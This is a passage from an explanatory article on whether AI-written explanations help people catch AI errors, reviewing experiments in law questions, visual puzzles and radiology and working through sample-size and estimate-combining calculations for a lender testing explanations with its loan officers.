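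Average accuracy is also a poor guide here because missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article about the August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Xu suggests that health AI should sometimes warn users not to rely heavily on an answer.

Language-model explanations can also help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test, separate from its work on visual puzzles. Each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six:

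| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A gain of 24 points is very large, and people with these explanations did better than the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. But each group had only 20 people, so I expect a repeat of the experiment would find a smaller gain. The article also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong advice, which is probably a copying error, so it's hard to know how strong the evidence on wrong advice is.

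In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw language-model explanations followed 84.2 percent of the correct advice but corrected only 16.2 percent of the wrong advice. They were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. A plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a short text line by line but cannot easily compare a written description of an abstract pattern with the picture.

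Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's reasoning step by step were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer (0.3 to 14.2). But each format came from a different prompt, which also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of the cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75 percent with short answers. That difference could account for several of the 7.2 points.

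The experiment doesn't support a general rule that AI improves diagnosis most when it explains its reasoning. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where some of the researchers work, drew that conclusion, but another group of radiologists, who saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did only 2.5 points better than those with no AI. Radiologists who saw short answers with little or no explanation did 5 points better. Neither gain was statistically significant.

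If a language model writes the explanations, it may help to include something the user can check independently. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to accept incorrect answers. The lender could, for example, link each statement about an applicant to the document it came from.

### Testing the explanations locally

With a range from 350 fewer correct decisions to 530 more, the lender should test the explanations before giving them to everyone. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

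n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² ≈ 15.7 / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 1,940 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 63.

A lender with 40 officers can't run either test, but it can have every officer work both with and without explanations, on cases assigned at random. This removes differences in ability between officers, so the number of decisions matters more than the number of people:

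decisions per condition ≈ 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the officers' accuracy, 0.75, and d is the difference to detect, written as a proportion.

| Difference to detect | Effect (g) | People per group, one condition each | Decisions per condition, everyone in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | 0.09 | 1,940 | 36,000 |
| 2 points | 0.2 | 393 | 7,400 |
| 3 points | 0.3 | 175 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 63 | 1,200 |

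Detecting the average effect would still take about 72,000 decisions, more than seven months of the officers' normal work. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 165 decisions per officer, which is realistic. The formula assumes that explanations help all officers about equally. Officers may also learn things from the explanations that improve their decisions when no explanation is shown, which would hide part of the benefit.

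The lender can learn more from a small test by combining its result with the pooled estimate. Suppose the lender collects 3,300 decisions per condition and finds that explanations raise accuracy by three points.

1. The pooled experiments predict a gain of 0.9 points, and true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points. The variance of this prediction is about 5.
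2. The test result has a standard error of about 1.07 points, so its variance is about 1.1.
3. The test gets a weight of 5 / (5 + 1.1) = 0.82, and the pooled estimate gets 0.18.
4. The combined estimate is 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 2.6 points, or 260 more correct decisions a month. Its interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.5 points.

If the test found no difference, the combined estimate would be about 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The lender would then have little reason to make officers read explanations for the sake of accuracy.

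The test cases need known outcomes, so the lender would have to use past loans. These leave out the applicants it refused, and the officers may find them easier or harder than new applications. The officers should also see the AI's advice at the same point in a decision as they do in their daily work. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, seeing the AI's answer before deciding tended to make people defer to it more, especially physicians who saw language-model explanations.

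The lender should record accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of medical AI, recommends the same comparison of predictions with and without explanations. It also advises researchers to document when clinicians override the AI and whether the AI fails more often for some groups of patients. Of 3,300 decisions, only 660 would involve wrong advice, enough to detect a change of about eight points, so a loss like the 6.5 points among Xu and colleagues' laypeople could easily go unnoticed. Adding cases with wrong advice would help, but officers who notice the extra mistakes may trust the AI less than they would in practice.

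It should also count bad loans approved and good applicants refused separately, since they have different costs. It should measure how long each decision takes, too. The heatmaps in the factory and X-ray experiments didn't slow people down, but several paragraphs of text might.

### Explanations for the people affected

Even if explanations don't help the officers, the lender may have other reasons to provide them. As Haag notes, organisations often have to explain AI output for transparency and accountability. If an explanation names low income as the reason for a refusal, the applicant may notice that the lender has the wrong figure and contest the decision. The accuracy experiments don't measure this benefit, because their participants decide about other people and nobody checks whether those people could spot a mistake.

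The lender could send explanations to refused applicants without showing them to officers beforehand. To test whether the explanations help people find errors, it could give volunteers made-up applications in which one recorded fact is wrong, explain the refusal to half of the volunteers, and count how many in each group find the error.
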